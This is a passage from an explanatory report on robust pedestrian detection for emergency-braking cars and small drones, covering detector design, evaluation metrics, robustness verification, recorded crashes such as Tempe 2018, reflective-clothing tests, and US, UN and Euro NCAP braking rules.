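# Robust pedestrian detection for cars and small drones: safety requirements and verification

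## How a network detects people, and what robustness means

Pedestrian detection is the task of finding the people in a camera image and marking where each of them is. Cars use it for automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes the car when it predicts a collision, and some small drones use it to follow a person or keep clear of one. Deep neural networks have replaced the older hand-designed methods. Such a network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. A training program sets its constants, called weights, using thousands of images in which the pedestrians are already labeled. Nobody writes down a rule for what a pedestrian looks like, so an engineer can't tell from the code whether the network will still find someone at dusk or in an unusual coat. The engineer has to test the network, prove something about it, or add other safeguards.

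A detector consists of a network and post-processing. Together they turn an image into boxes around objects, each with a class ("pedestrian", "car") and a confidence score. A detector is robust if its correct output stays correct when the input changes in a stated way.

### From camera frame to brake command

SMIRK is an emergency-braking demonstrator whose developers published its requirements, training data and safety argument in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). It runs only in simulation, on a rural road in clear daylight with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar picks up an object ahead, software computes the time to collision, assuming that car and object both hold their course and speed. If that time is under four seconds, the software passes the latest camera frame to the detector. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a car four seconds from a person standing in the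 road is about 78 metres away.

The detector belongs to the YOLO family. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, who work for the company that develops it, call it the most widely deployed type of real-time detector in industry (*Ultralytics YOLO26*, 2026). Most of the detector's layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, often three by three, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the values underneath by the weights and adds the results. The sum is high where the image matches the pattern in the weights, such as an edge. The next layer does the same with the previous layer's output. Later layers respond to larger and more complicated patterns, on increasingly coarse grids of positions.

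The last layers convert these values into candidate boxes. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the report of an annual contest for programs that prove properties of networks, includes a cut-down YOLO network. It takes a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels and outputs a grid of 13 by 13 cells with five boxes per cell, which makes 845 candidates. Most of them cover background and have low scores, and the detector discards them because they fall below a minimum score called the confidence threshold.

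Several of the remaining boxes usually surround the same person. Non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and then does the same with the next-highest-scoring box left. In a crowd this can delete a real person's box, because the boxes around two people standing close together may overlap as much as two boxes around one person. Most convolutional detectors still depend on this step, according to Jocher and colleagues, but their YOLO26 has an output branch trained to produce a single box per object.

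A single frame is weak evidence, so many systems add a tracker, which links boxes from successive frames into one moving object with a speed and a predicted path. SMIRK's camera delivers ten frames a second, and at 70 km/h the car travels about two metres between frames. SMIRK leaves tracking to its radar, but its requirements still limit how often the detector may miss a pedestrian. In 99% of five-frame sequences, it may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one frame. An object's class must also stay consistent between frames. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) recounts that several sensors on an Uber test vehicle had detected the pedestrian before the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, but the software never settled on one class for the object and so could not predict its path.

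After SMIRK detects a pedestrian, it runs two more checks before braking. A second network flags images that look unlike the training data, and a set of rules rejects physically impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the combined confidence passes a threshold, the car brakes at full power. The developers added these checks because braking for a pedestrian who isn't there can kill, just as missing a real one can. The driver can still brake if the system misses a pedestrian, but can do nothing if the car brakes hard by mistake.

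### Counting the errors

Testers score a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that annotators have drawn. They measure agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the area where two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. Suppose an annotator's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far right. The overlap is 3,000 pixels, the total area is 5,000, and the IoU is 0.6. Pedestrian benchmarks commonly use a threshold of more than 0.5, so the person counts as found. If the shift is 20 pixels, the IoU falls to 0.33, and the tester records two errors, a missed person and a false box.

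Now suppose the test set has 100 images showing 200 people, and the tester scores the same detector at two confidence thresholds:

| Confidence threshold | People found | People missed | False boxes | Miss rate | False positives per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 180 | 20 | 10 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 192 | 8 | 60 | 4% | 0.6 |

The miss rate is the share of people present that the detector fails to report. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate but produces more false positives, so neither figure is very informative alone. Testers count false positives per image rather than as a percentage of correct rejections, because an image has no definite number of places where the detector could have drawn a box but didn't.

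Benchmarks usually summarise the trade-off in one number, the log-average miss rate, which is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine settings from 0.01 to 1 false positive per image. Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* warns that a single average reveals little about where a model is weak. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022) provide good evidence for this in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*. They trained 44 detectors of four designs on CityPersons, a standard collection of street images, then scored them separately on clearly visible people within about 22 metres, their estimate of the braking distance from 30 km/h. The validation images contain 348 such people and 1,269 clearly visible people further away, so the usual average mostly reflects the distant ones. The ranking of the designs changed when only the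 near group counted.

Their results also show the limits of lowering the threshold. Even at 0.01, which keeps almost every candidate, seven of the 44 detectors missed someone in the near group, though the miss rate was at most 0.29%, or one person in 348. Ghost detections, boxes with no relation to any pedestrian, were frequent. With the threshold set to minimize misses in the near group, even the detector with the fewest ghosts produced 0.48 per image. A car could not brake for every ghost, which is a practical reason to confirm detections with radar and to use tracking.

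All of these figures depend on how the annotators defined a pedestrian. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that a dictionary definition, a person going on foot, excludes anyone in a wheelchair.

### What a small drone computes

A drone system with a graphics processor can detect people much as a car does. The system in *End-to-End Real-Time Drone-Based Person Detection Framework Using Deep Learning* (2026) runs a small YOLO model on every frame and keeps only the boxes of the pedestrian class. A nano-drone, which weighs a few tens of grams and computes on a microcontroller, has much less computing power. In *BlankSkip*, Marra, Motetti and colleagues (2026) ran a bounding-box detector for bottles and tin cans, not people, on the 27-gram Crazyflie, the usual research model, at an average of 1.86 frames per second.

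Networks with a narrower job run faster. Cereda, Giusti and Palossi (2026), in *NanoCockpit*, list two trackers from 2023 that follow a single pedestrian at 28 and 43 frames per second. They also flew a network called PULP-Frontnet, which computes one person's position and orientation relative to the drone without using a bounding box. It processes 48 images a second, each 160 by 96 pixels. A filter smooths the estimates, and a controller tries to keep the drone 1.5 metres in front of the person. With a walking subject who was not in the training data, the average horizontal error was 0.80 metres, more than half the intended distance. The network always outputs a position and gives no confidence score, so it outputs a position even when the image shows an empty room.

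Other nano-drones do not represent people at all. Niculescu, Lamberti and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs*, describe a navigation network, dating from 2021, whose entire output can be two bytes: one for the probability of a collision and one for steering. The flight software turns the probability p into a forward speed:

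speed = target speed × (1 − p)²

The drone slows to 4% of its target speed when the network's output p is 0.8, but flies at 49% when p is 0.3. The developers saw p swing from above 0.8 to below 0.3 for a single frontal obstacle, so they added a running total that grows while p stays above 0.3 and lowers the speed. They also smoothed the speed command. Tracking in a car applies the same remedy to bounding boxes instead of a single number.

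Miss rate and IoU do not apply to such a network. A tester can instead check how often the collision output agrees with the labels on a set of images, or fly the drone and measure what happens. The output agreed with the labels about 90% of the time on images from the drone's own camera. In one flight at 1.41 m/s, the drone stopped 0.42 metres short of an obstacle that had appeared 1.5 metres ahead. If it had not stopped, the two bytes would not have shown whether the network had missed a person or a wall. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (Zango and Lan, 2026) treats this loss of interpretability as a trade-off for a design that needs little memory and reacts quickly.

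### Four kinds of change

Natural variation is change in the scene itself, within the conditions the system is designed for (its operational design domain). For pedestrian detection, *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) lists illumination, clothing, crowd density and occlusion (something hiding part of the person).

Sensor corruption degrades the image without changing the scene. The tiny monochrome cameras on nano-drones produce images with noise, motion blur and vignetting (darkening towards the corners). Zango and Lan recommend adding artificial noise and blur to the training images so that the network learns to handle them.

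Researchers call data out-of-distribution when it is unlike the detector's training data, so the label depends more on the detector's training than on the scene. SMIRK's training images include no heavy snowfall, so heavy snow would be out-of-distribution for it, but the same snow would be natural variation for a detector trained on images from a Swedish winter. The risk is that the detector gives a confident answer that its training doesn't support. SMIRK's developers tested for this by moving cones, cubes and spheres across the road.

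Deliberate manipulation differs from all of these because someone chooses the change to cause an error. *Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) targets PULP-Frontnet, whose four output numbers steer a drone, so an attacker who can alter those numbers can move the drone. A low average error rate gives little protection against an attacker, who needs only one input that fails.

### Local robustness, testing and proof

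To test or prove robustness, an engineer has to state exactly which changes count. Let x be an image, f the network, and S(x) the perturbation set, the exact set of changed versions of x under consideration. Let ψ be the property that the output should have. The network is locally robust at x if:

for every x′ in S(x), ψ(f(x′)) holds

"Local" means that the statement covers only one image and those close to it. In the most studied case, f is a classifier, which gives one label to a whole picture, and S(x) contains every image whose pixel values each differ from those of x by at most a small amount ε. The property holds if the label is the same for every image in S(x). *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) also requires the label to be correct. The formula in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local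 Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) requires only that the label not change, so a network that reliably overlooked a person would satisfy it.

Choosing ψ is harder for a detector because it outputs a varying number of boxes. The VNN-COMP benchmark counts its small YOLO network as robust if at least one box still detects the same object with a score above the threshold. This property applies to the raw network output, before non-maximum suppression, so it rules out a miss only at that stage. It also allows any number of extra false boxes. Another property, which *LipSSD* (2026) credits to Cohen and colleagues, applies to single-object detectors and concerns the lowest IoU that any image in the set can produce.

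A test checks one x′ at a time. The 52-by-52 colour image has 8,112 pixel values, and even if each can only stay the same or move one brightness step up or down, S(x) contains more than 10^3,800 images. One failing image refutes the property, but a million passes leave nearly all of the set unexamined, even if the tester searches cleverly for bad cases. A verifier is a program that attempts a proof. It analyses the whole set at once for counterexamples, usually by computing bounds on the network's values. If it can show that no counterexample exists, the property holds for every image in S(x). Many verifiers use approximations and may return "unknown", but a sound verifier never reports a false property as proved.

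Formal verification is hard to scale. SMIRK's camera image has more than 130 times as many pixels as the benchmark's, and *LipSSD* describes formal verification of detectors as still limited in scope and not yet applicable to large detection models. The evidence for the detectors that cars use comes mostly from testing.

Proofs and tests share a weakness because both depend on a person's choice of S(x). Swapping a pedestrian's light coat for a dark one changes hundreds of pixels by large amounts, so the new image falls far outside any small ε-set. Most of the images inside the set differ from the original by faint speckle that no camera is likely to produce. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a set that captures realistic conditions as critical to a meaningful guarantee, but for many conditions nobody can define such a set mathematically. *Toward Certified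 Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives the example of snow, whose variation no simple formula describes. One alternative is to train a second network to generate the variations. The proof then covers the images that network can generate, which may not resemble real snowy streets.

An engineer also cannot simply require the detector to be right on every image that contains a pedestrian. *CAMUS* (2019) points out that anyone who could identify those images without error would already have solved the detection problem. It proposes including a simulator in the proof, because the positions of simulated pedestrians are known. The guarantee would then hold for simulated pedestrians, and someone would still have to show that real ones look enough like them.

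## What recorded failures show

Crash investigations and track tests cover the whole car, from sensor to brake, so they can expose faults that scores on labeled images would miss. However, they often leave it unclear which component failed.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting, and she was crossing outside a crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, carried radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

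Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 71 km/h and was still more than 100 metres away. The software never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
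| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the software used a default rule for each class. It treated vehicles and bicycles as following their lane and "other" objects as stationary. For four seconds it therefore predicted that the woman would stand still or travel along the road, when she was walking across it. Even the right class might not have been enough, because the software could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only for an object that it kept classifying as a pedestrian.

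By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer stop in time within Uber's limits on deceleration and how quickly it could build up. On the NTSB's figures, it needed roughly 40 metres and had about 22. The software then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to avoid violent maneuvers for hazards that didn't exist. After the delay, the software sounded an alert and planned only a gentle slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the severity of a collision. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h. SMIRK's developers also worried about violent maneuvers for nonexistent hazards, and responded with extra checks on each detection.

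The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's distraction by a phone, and that Uber's inadequate safety culture led to several contributing factors. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking (AEB) whenever its own software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with AEB switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 16 km/h in the other three. These results are a best case because the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

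In the Tempe crash, a per-frame miss rate would have counted the wrong classifications but not the loss of the pedestrian's earlier positions, which contributed much to the failure. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. This is the company's own estimate for a crash it had already studied closely, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual crossings.

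### Reflective clothing at night

Clothing is a more ordinary source of variation than a software fault, and testers can control it. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three small 2023 SUVs for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body. Each car approached a crosswalk at 40 km/h (25 mph) while an adult dummy crossed from the near or the far side. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, black clothes under a reflective running jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips at the joints and limbs. The testers set the crosswalk lighting to 0, 10 or 20 lux. US federal guidance recommends 20 lux.

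The Subaru Forester hit the dummy in one of its 53 trials. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of 55 trials and the Mazda CX-5 in 88% of 59. These results depend on the mix of outfits and lighting, so they do not show crash rates on ordinary roads.

The strips had the clearest effect. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all for a dummy wearing them, at any light level, although the strips help human drivers recognize a walking person by highlighting the movement of the limbs. The effect of the jacket depended on the car and the light. On an unlit road with low beams, the Mazda slowed by 53% for the jacket and 30% for plain black clothes. At 20 lux, it slowed more for black clothes (84%) than for the jacket (62%). The Honda never slowed for the jacket, but it did slow for black or white clothes under street lighting. A test that varied only the clothing or only the lighting would have missed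 this interaction.

Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may break up the human outline that the software expects, but they didn't examine the software. They tested three cars at one speed with one adult dummy, ran no more than three trials per condition and did no inferential statistics. Their strips were on black cloth, and the result might be different on the bright fluorescent material that road workers usually wear.

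ADAC, the German motoring club, tested how well cars detect pedestrians in reflective clothing in a study it announced on October 27, 2026. It used six cars: a Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra. For each car and scenario, the testers first found the highest speed at which the car could avoid a dummy without warning clothing in the dark. They then changed the dummy's clothing. All six cars still avoided an adult dummy in an ordinary high-visibility vest. Almost all detected an adult dummy in the standard reflective workwear of builders and rescue crews far too late or not at all. All had detected a child dummy in dark clothes, but nearly every one failed when the child dummy had reflective clothing and a school bag.

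Only the Mercedes detected a child in reflective clothing coming out from behind a parked car, but it also had trouble with the workwear, according to Heute's *Notbremssysteme erkennen Kinder mit Warnwesten nicht*. The results don't show that the Mercedes was the best of the six, because ADAC chose a separate speed for each car. A car that coped with the plain dummy only at low speed would have faced an easier test than one that coped at high speed.

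The test speed also affects how to interpret a failure. When a car is tested at the highest speed at which it can still stop in time, even a short delay in detection causes a collision, which the car might have avoided at a lower speed. For the same reason, the results for the ordinary vest are more reassuring, since the vest did not delay detection enough to cause a collision for any of the cars. ADAC's announcement gives neither the speeds nor the number of runs. The child test also seems to have changed the clothing and the bag together.

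ADAC's spokesman told the news agency dpa-AFX that the club's experts suspect reflective strips close to the ground, such as those on work trousers (*Stichprobe*, 2026). The club puts more blame on the software that classifies road users than on the sensors. tv3.lt, a Lithuanian news site, adds that the problem may affect both camera-only cars and cars that combine cameras with radar. The Mercedes result shows that at least one production car can handle the child scenario, but a track test can't show whether the others missed the dummy, scored it too low or misclassified it.

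Tests by AAA, the American motoring federation, had similar results. *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*, in the AASHTO Journal, reports that the effects of high-visibility clothing ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. All three organizations found that the outcome depends on the particular garment and car, so a pass with one reflective garment is little evidence of how a car will perform with another. ADAC still advises people to wear reflective clothing because it judges that the benefit of being visible to human drivers is much larger than the risk of interfering with the braking system.

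### Collisions with driverless cars

On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had got out of a car in a line of stopped traffic and crossed quickly behind a large SUV and in front of the taxi. The taxi was travelling at 27 km/h, and the child had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

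Waymo says its software detected the child immediately and braked to 10 km/h before contact. Using a model, the company estimates that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 23 km/h, as Thubron reported in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*. If Waymo's account is right, a more robust detector would have made no difference, because no detector can find a child while an SUV hides them from every sensor. But the comparison seems to assume that the human would have approached at the same speed, and a careful driver might have gone more slowly. The road-safety regulator NHTSA noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Its investigation covers whether the taxi was cautious enough, according to *Es hatte noch gebremst* (2026), an article on the trade site electrive.

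Crash records for driverless cars also include pedestrians whom another vehicle hit first. In July 2026 a car struck a woman on Venice Boulevard in Los Angeles, swerved across the road and hit a Waymo taxi (ABC7 San Francisco, *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California*, 2026). Waymo's federal crash report includes the woman's serious injury, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. The following month in Dallas, a car hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, police told CBS News (*Man dies after being hit by car*, 2026). Counting every pedestrian casualty in crashes involving Waymo cars as a software failure would wrongly include both.

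### What AEB and driverless fleets have prevented

*Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (IIHS, 2022) found that cars with pedestrian AEB have 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without it, and 30% fewer that cause injury. These figures come from real roads, where people wear all sorts of clothes, so they are better evidence of overall benefit than any track test. But IIHS found no difference between the two groups on unlit roads at night, and Kidd and Spivey note that nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen in darkness.

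Newer systems probably do better at night. In AAA's night-time tests, cars avoided the dummy in none of the runs in 2019 and in 60% of them in 2025. In the other 40% or so, the cars failed to detect an adult dummy, according to Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025).

The largest figures for driverless cars come from Waymo, which in January 2026 reported 127 million fully autonomous miles (about 205 million kilometres) with a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers would have. This covers all serious injuries, including those to people inside cars, so it isn't a rate for pedestrians. *Es hatte noch gebremst* also points out that the taxis have mostly driven at low speed in limited, precisely mapped areas with predictable traffic. A fair comparison needs human drivers on similar streets at similar speeds.

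### The argument from fleet records

An operator with a record like this could argue that robustness guarantees are unnecessary, and the case is strong for ordinary driving on the same streets with the same software. The record measures injuries, which are what people want to prevent, and it reflects the sensors, tracker, software and brakes working together. A proof about a detector covers only one component and one set of perturbations. Proving that small pixel changes don't affect the detector would not have exposed the fault in Tempe, which was in how the software handled an object after its classification changed.

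Driving records provide less evidence about safety in rare conditions. If the chance of an injury is p per kilometre, the chance of driving n kilometres without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n kilometres without an injury rule out only rates above roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. Suppose that one kilometre in 100,000 involves a person in reflective workwear on an unlit road. Waymo's 205 million kilometres would then include 2,050 such kilometres. Even with no injuries in those kilometres, the true rate in these conditions could still be as high as one injury every 680 kilometres.

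Uber's record before the Tempe crash gave little warning of it. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. In the previous 18 months, its cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while in autonomous mode, none of which involved a car hitting a pedestrian. The operators could also take over, so the record reflects the combined performance of the software and a human.

The calculation also assumes that each kilometre is an independent trial, but cars with the same software can all fail in the same way at once. When a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, groups of Waymo taxis stopped at intersections and stayed there, according to Thubron. The event shows that one unusual condition can affect much of a fleet on the same day.

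Software updates create another problem, because a driving record covers only the versions the cars were running at the time. An update may remove a fault, as ADAC hopes will happen with reflective clothing, or it may fail to. Waymo changed its software after someone filmed one of its taxis illegally driving around a stopped school bus, but its cars kept passing stopped buses in Austin, Texas, despite several attempted fixes, according to School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student*. Human error also contributed in one Austin case. The taxi stopped and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had its signals on, and the worker wrongly answered no, as Land Line reported in *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). An operator can apply an old record to a new version only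 with evidence that the new version does at least as well in the situations that matter. For rare situations, that evidence has to come from deliberate tests or from proof.

The same applies to new places. Waymo cited its 127 million miles when it launched in Miami, though it had probably driven few of them there. Much of the record carries over if Miami's people, streets and weather resemble those in the older areas, but someone has to check that they do.

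Moving from cars to a small drone is a much bigger change than moving a car to a new city. These crash investigations, clothing tests and injury rates all concern cars, and a drone that follows a person has a different camera, viewpoint and detection network. Its developer would need a record of both injuries and hours flown near people before making the same argument from injury rates.

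## What rules and standards require

Car safety rules and ratings cover the braking of the whole vehicle, usually tested on a track with a dummy. International standards describe the work engineers should do and the evidence they should keep. Drone rules mostly limit where a drone flies and how much harm it could do if it hit someone. None of them sets a maximum miss rate for a detector or a robustness radius, the largest image change (the ε of a perturbation set) that the detector must withstand.

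### The US braking standard

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), published in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, covers cars and light trucks up to 4,536 kg. Their AEB must work for pedestrians at any speed between 10 and 73 km/h. In the track tests, the car must warn the driver and brake by itself without touching the mannequin at all:

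| Mannequin | Car speed (km/h) | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing from the right at 5 km/h, in line with the car's centre | 10–60 | Day, low beams, high beams |
| Adult crossing from the right at 5 km/h, in line with the car's right side | 10–60 | Day |
| Adult crossing from the left at 8 km/h | 10–60 | Day |
| Child walking out from behind two parked cars at 5 km/h | 10–50 | Day |
| Adult standing in the road, facing away | 10–55 | Day, low beams, high beams |
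| Adult walking along the road at 5 km/h, facing away | 10–65 | Day, low beams, high beams |

The tester may pick any speed in the range, so the result must hold for every speed in it, but each run checks only one. This requirement has the same form as local robustness. The standard does not specify how many runs are needed.

The lighting rules leave a large gap between dark tests, which need 0.2 lux or less, and daylight tests, which need at least 2,000 lux, so no test takes place at dusk or under ordinary street lighting. The Honda and Mazda that Kidd and Spivey tested did not respond to reflective strips at 10 and 20 lux, both within this gap. Testers also avoid rain, fog, smoke and low sun ahead of the car. The track is dry, the sensors are clean, and nothing except the test equipment stands within 7.4 metres of the car's path. The tests do not vary the mannequin's clothing.

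A car could pass all of these tests without facing the conditions of the Tempe crash. The crossing tests only go up to 60 km/h, and the Uber car was going faster. The woman came from the car's left at night, but the test from that side is run only in daylight.

The standard also includes two tests for false braking. The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, then between two parked cars, and its automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g to the driver's own braking. Neither test contains anything that looks like a person. Both also run above 73 km/h, where the standard no longer requires pedestrian AEB to work, so a car could pass them with its pedestrian function inactive. A developer who lowers the confidence threshold to pass the mannequin tests would learn little from these two tests about the extra false positives.

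The car must also check itself continuously for malfunctions, including a blocked sensor, such as a camera covered in mud, and warn the driver of any it finds. This check does not detect when a network fails to detect people in a certain kind of jacket, because every part of that system is working normally.

### The dispute over the deadline

Manufacturers must comply by September 1, 2029. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the date to September 1, 2031, and to 2032 for small manufacturers. The extension is still a proposed rule with a 60-day comment period, although the headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* presents it as settled. The 2029 date stays in force until NHTSA adopts a final rule.

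NHTSA's reason for the delay is that the technology has improved less than it expected. In its preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Manufacturers in the United States certify their own cars, and Land Line's article *NHTSA* quotes the agency's worry that they might be unable to certify some models and so could not sell them.

The industry has opposed the rule from the start. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that its trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, challenged the rule in court in January 2025 and that the court put the case on hold the following month. The group calls the standard practically impossible to meet with available technology, according to a Reuters report on Boursorama, *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*.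 Its main public example is the requirement to stop for a vehicle ahead from 100 km/h, which does not involve pedestrians.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous to road users. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes the group's complaint that the same government is speeding up the deployment of self-driving cars, which also rely on automatic braking. NHTSA itself had earlier estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million.

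The published tests give each side some support. The Subaru that Kidd and Spivey tested almost always avoided the dummy, so at least one ordinary car could already do well in the dark. But those trials were all at 40 km/h, and a car at 60 km/h needs more than twice the distance to brake. NHTSA has also asked for data on false braking, which matters because a car that must never touch the dummy has to brake early, when it has weaker evidence of a pedestrian.

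### UN Regulation 152

The EU, Japan and many other jurisdictions use UN Regulation 152 instead. Its original 2020 text, available from the automotive data service MarkLines, describes it as an "if-fitted" regulation, meaning that it sets the performance of any AEB system a car has, while each jurisdiction decides whether cars must have one. The EU's General Safety Regulation has required pedestrian AEB on all new cars since July 2026. An approval authority must approve each type of car before the manufacturer can sell it, whereas in the US the manufacturer certifies its own cars.

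The pass criterion also differs. Regulation 152 sets a maximum impact speed for each test speed, and an amendment that phased in tougher pedestrian tests from May 2024 lowered those limits to match the ones for hitting another car, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. A passenger car must now avoid the pedestrian dummy completely at test speeds up to about 40 km/h. In a 60 km/h test, it may still hit the dummy at up to 35 km/h, whereas FMVSS 127 allows no contact at that test speed.

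Regulation 152 has a section on robustness, by which it means repeatability. Testers run each scenario twice. If the car fails one run, they may repeat it once, and the car passes the scenario if the repeat succeeds. A car that fails one run in five at random would pass both runs with probability 0.64 and pass after a repeat with probability 0.256, so it would pass any one scenario about 90% of the time. Most such cars would still fail the full set of tests, because a second rule limits failed runs to 10% of all pedestrian runs. Both rules help to reveal cars that behave erratically in the test conditions, but they give no information about other conditions.

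The pedestrian tests take place in daylight. In September 2025 Germany proposed that the UN working party on automated vehicles take up pedestrian AEB at night, and several delegations reacted positively, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations*. A smaller group was revising the regulation during 2026. The comments put to it in June were about the wording on road grip and collision warnings, and GlobalAutoRegs lists further meetings up to November. The US standard is therefore well ahead in its written requirements for darkness, though no car has to meet them yet.

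### Euro NCAP's robustness layers

Euro NCAP is a consumer programme that rates new cars sold in Europe. It has no legal force, but manufacturers compete for its star ratings, and it can change its tests faster than a regulator can. From 2026 it rates how well AEB works under small changes to the standard tests. Testers change one parameter of a scenario from the 2023 protocol, and Euro NCAP calls each such change a robustness layer. One layer adds clutter, which is street furniture or other road users near the pedestrian that don't completely hide the pedestrian from the car.

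In *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues searched crash records for suitable layers. Their project, which included Toyota and Volvo, supplied proposals for Euro NCAP's technical bulletin on the subject. They focused on crashes in which the car drives straight ahead and the pedestrian crosses its path. These made up 52 to 69% of car-to-pedestrian crashes and 63 to 82% of the deaths, depending on the data set. Something may have obstructed the view in 41% of the German cases.

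Crash data from Germany and Sweden support the German proposal for night tests. In the German injury data, 28% of the crossing crashes happened at night, dusk or dawn, compared with 57% in a Swedish database of fatal crashes. The size of this gap is unreliable because the Swedish sample has only 79 crashes and the two countries have different hours of daylight.

The crash records also help to judge the upper test speed of 60 km/h. Petersson and colleagues used 471 reconstructed German crashes. Two seconds before impact, the cars were travelling at an average of 37 km/h (standard deviation 14 km/h) when the pedestrian came from the right and 44 km/h (standard deviation 16 km/h) when the pedestrian came from the left. If the speeds roughly follow a normal distribution, about 94% of the first group and 84% of the second were below 60 km/h. The test speeds therefore cover most crashes in Germany,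 but they would cover fewer in places where people cross faster roads, as in Tempe.

Changing one parameter at a time makes it easier to identify why a car failed and to repeat the test in another laboratory. If the car brakes for the plain dummy but fails with clutter behind it, the clutter is the likely cause. Petersson and colleagues chose their variations with this in mind. However, this method can miss interactions between conditions, such as the one between the reflective jacket and the street lighting for the Mazda that Kidd and Spivey tested. Euro NCAP could cover such combinations in its next update, due in 2029, but the number of tests grows quickly. Five conditions with three settings each make 243 combinations at a single speed.

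### Standards for the engineering work

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) address how a carmaker should design a detector and decide whether it has enough evidence, on which track tests give little guidance. Each document covers a different source of danger.

ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken wire, a software bug or a memory error that alters one of the network's weights. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injury could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. The rating determines how rigorous the development must be. The standard also sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, and the strictest is fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Engineers can't simply apply that figure to a detector's errors, because a network that misses a person in one image will miss them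 every time it processes the same image, even if the hardware has no fault.

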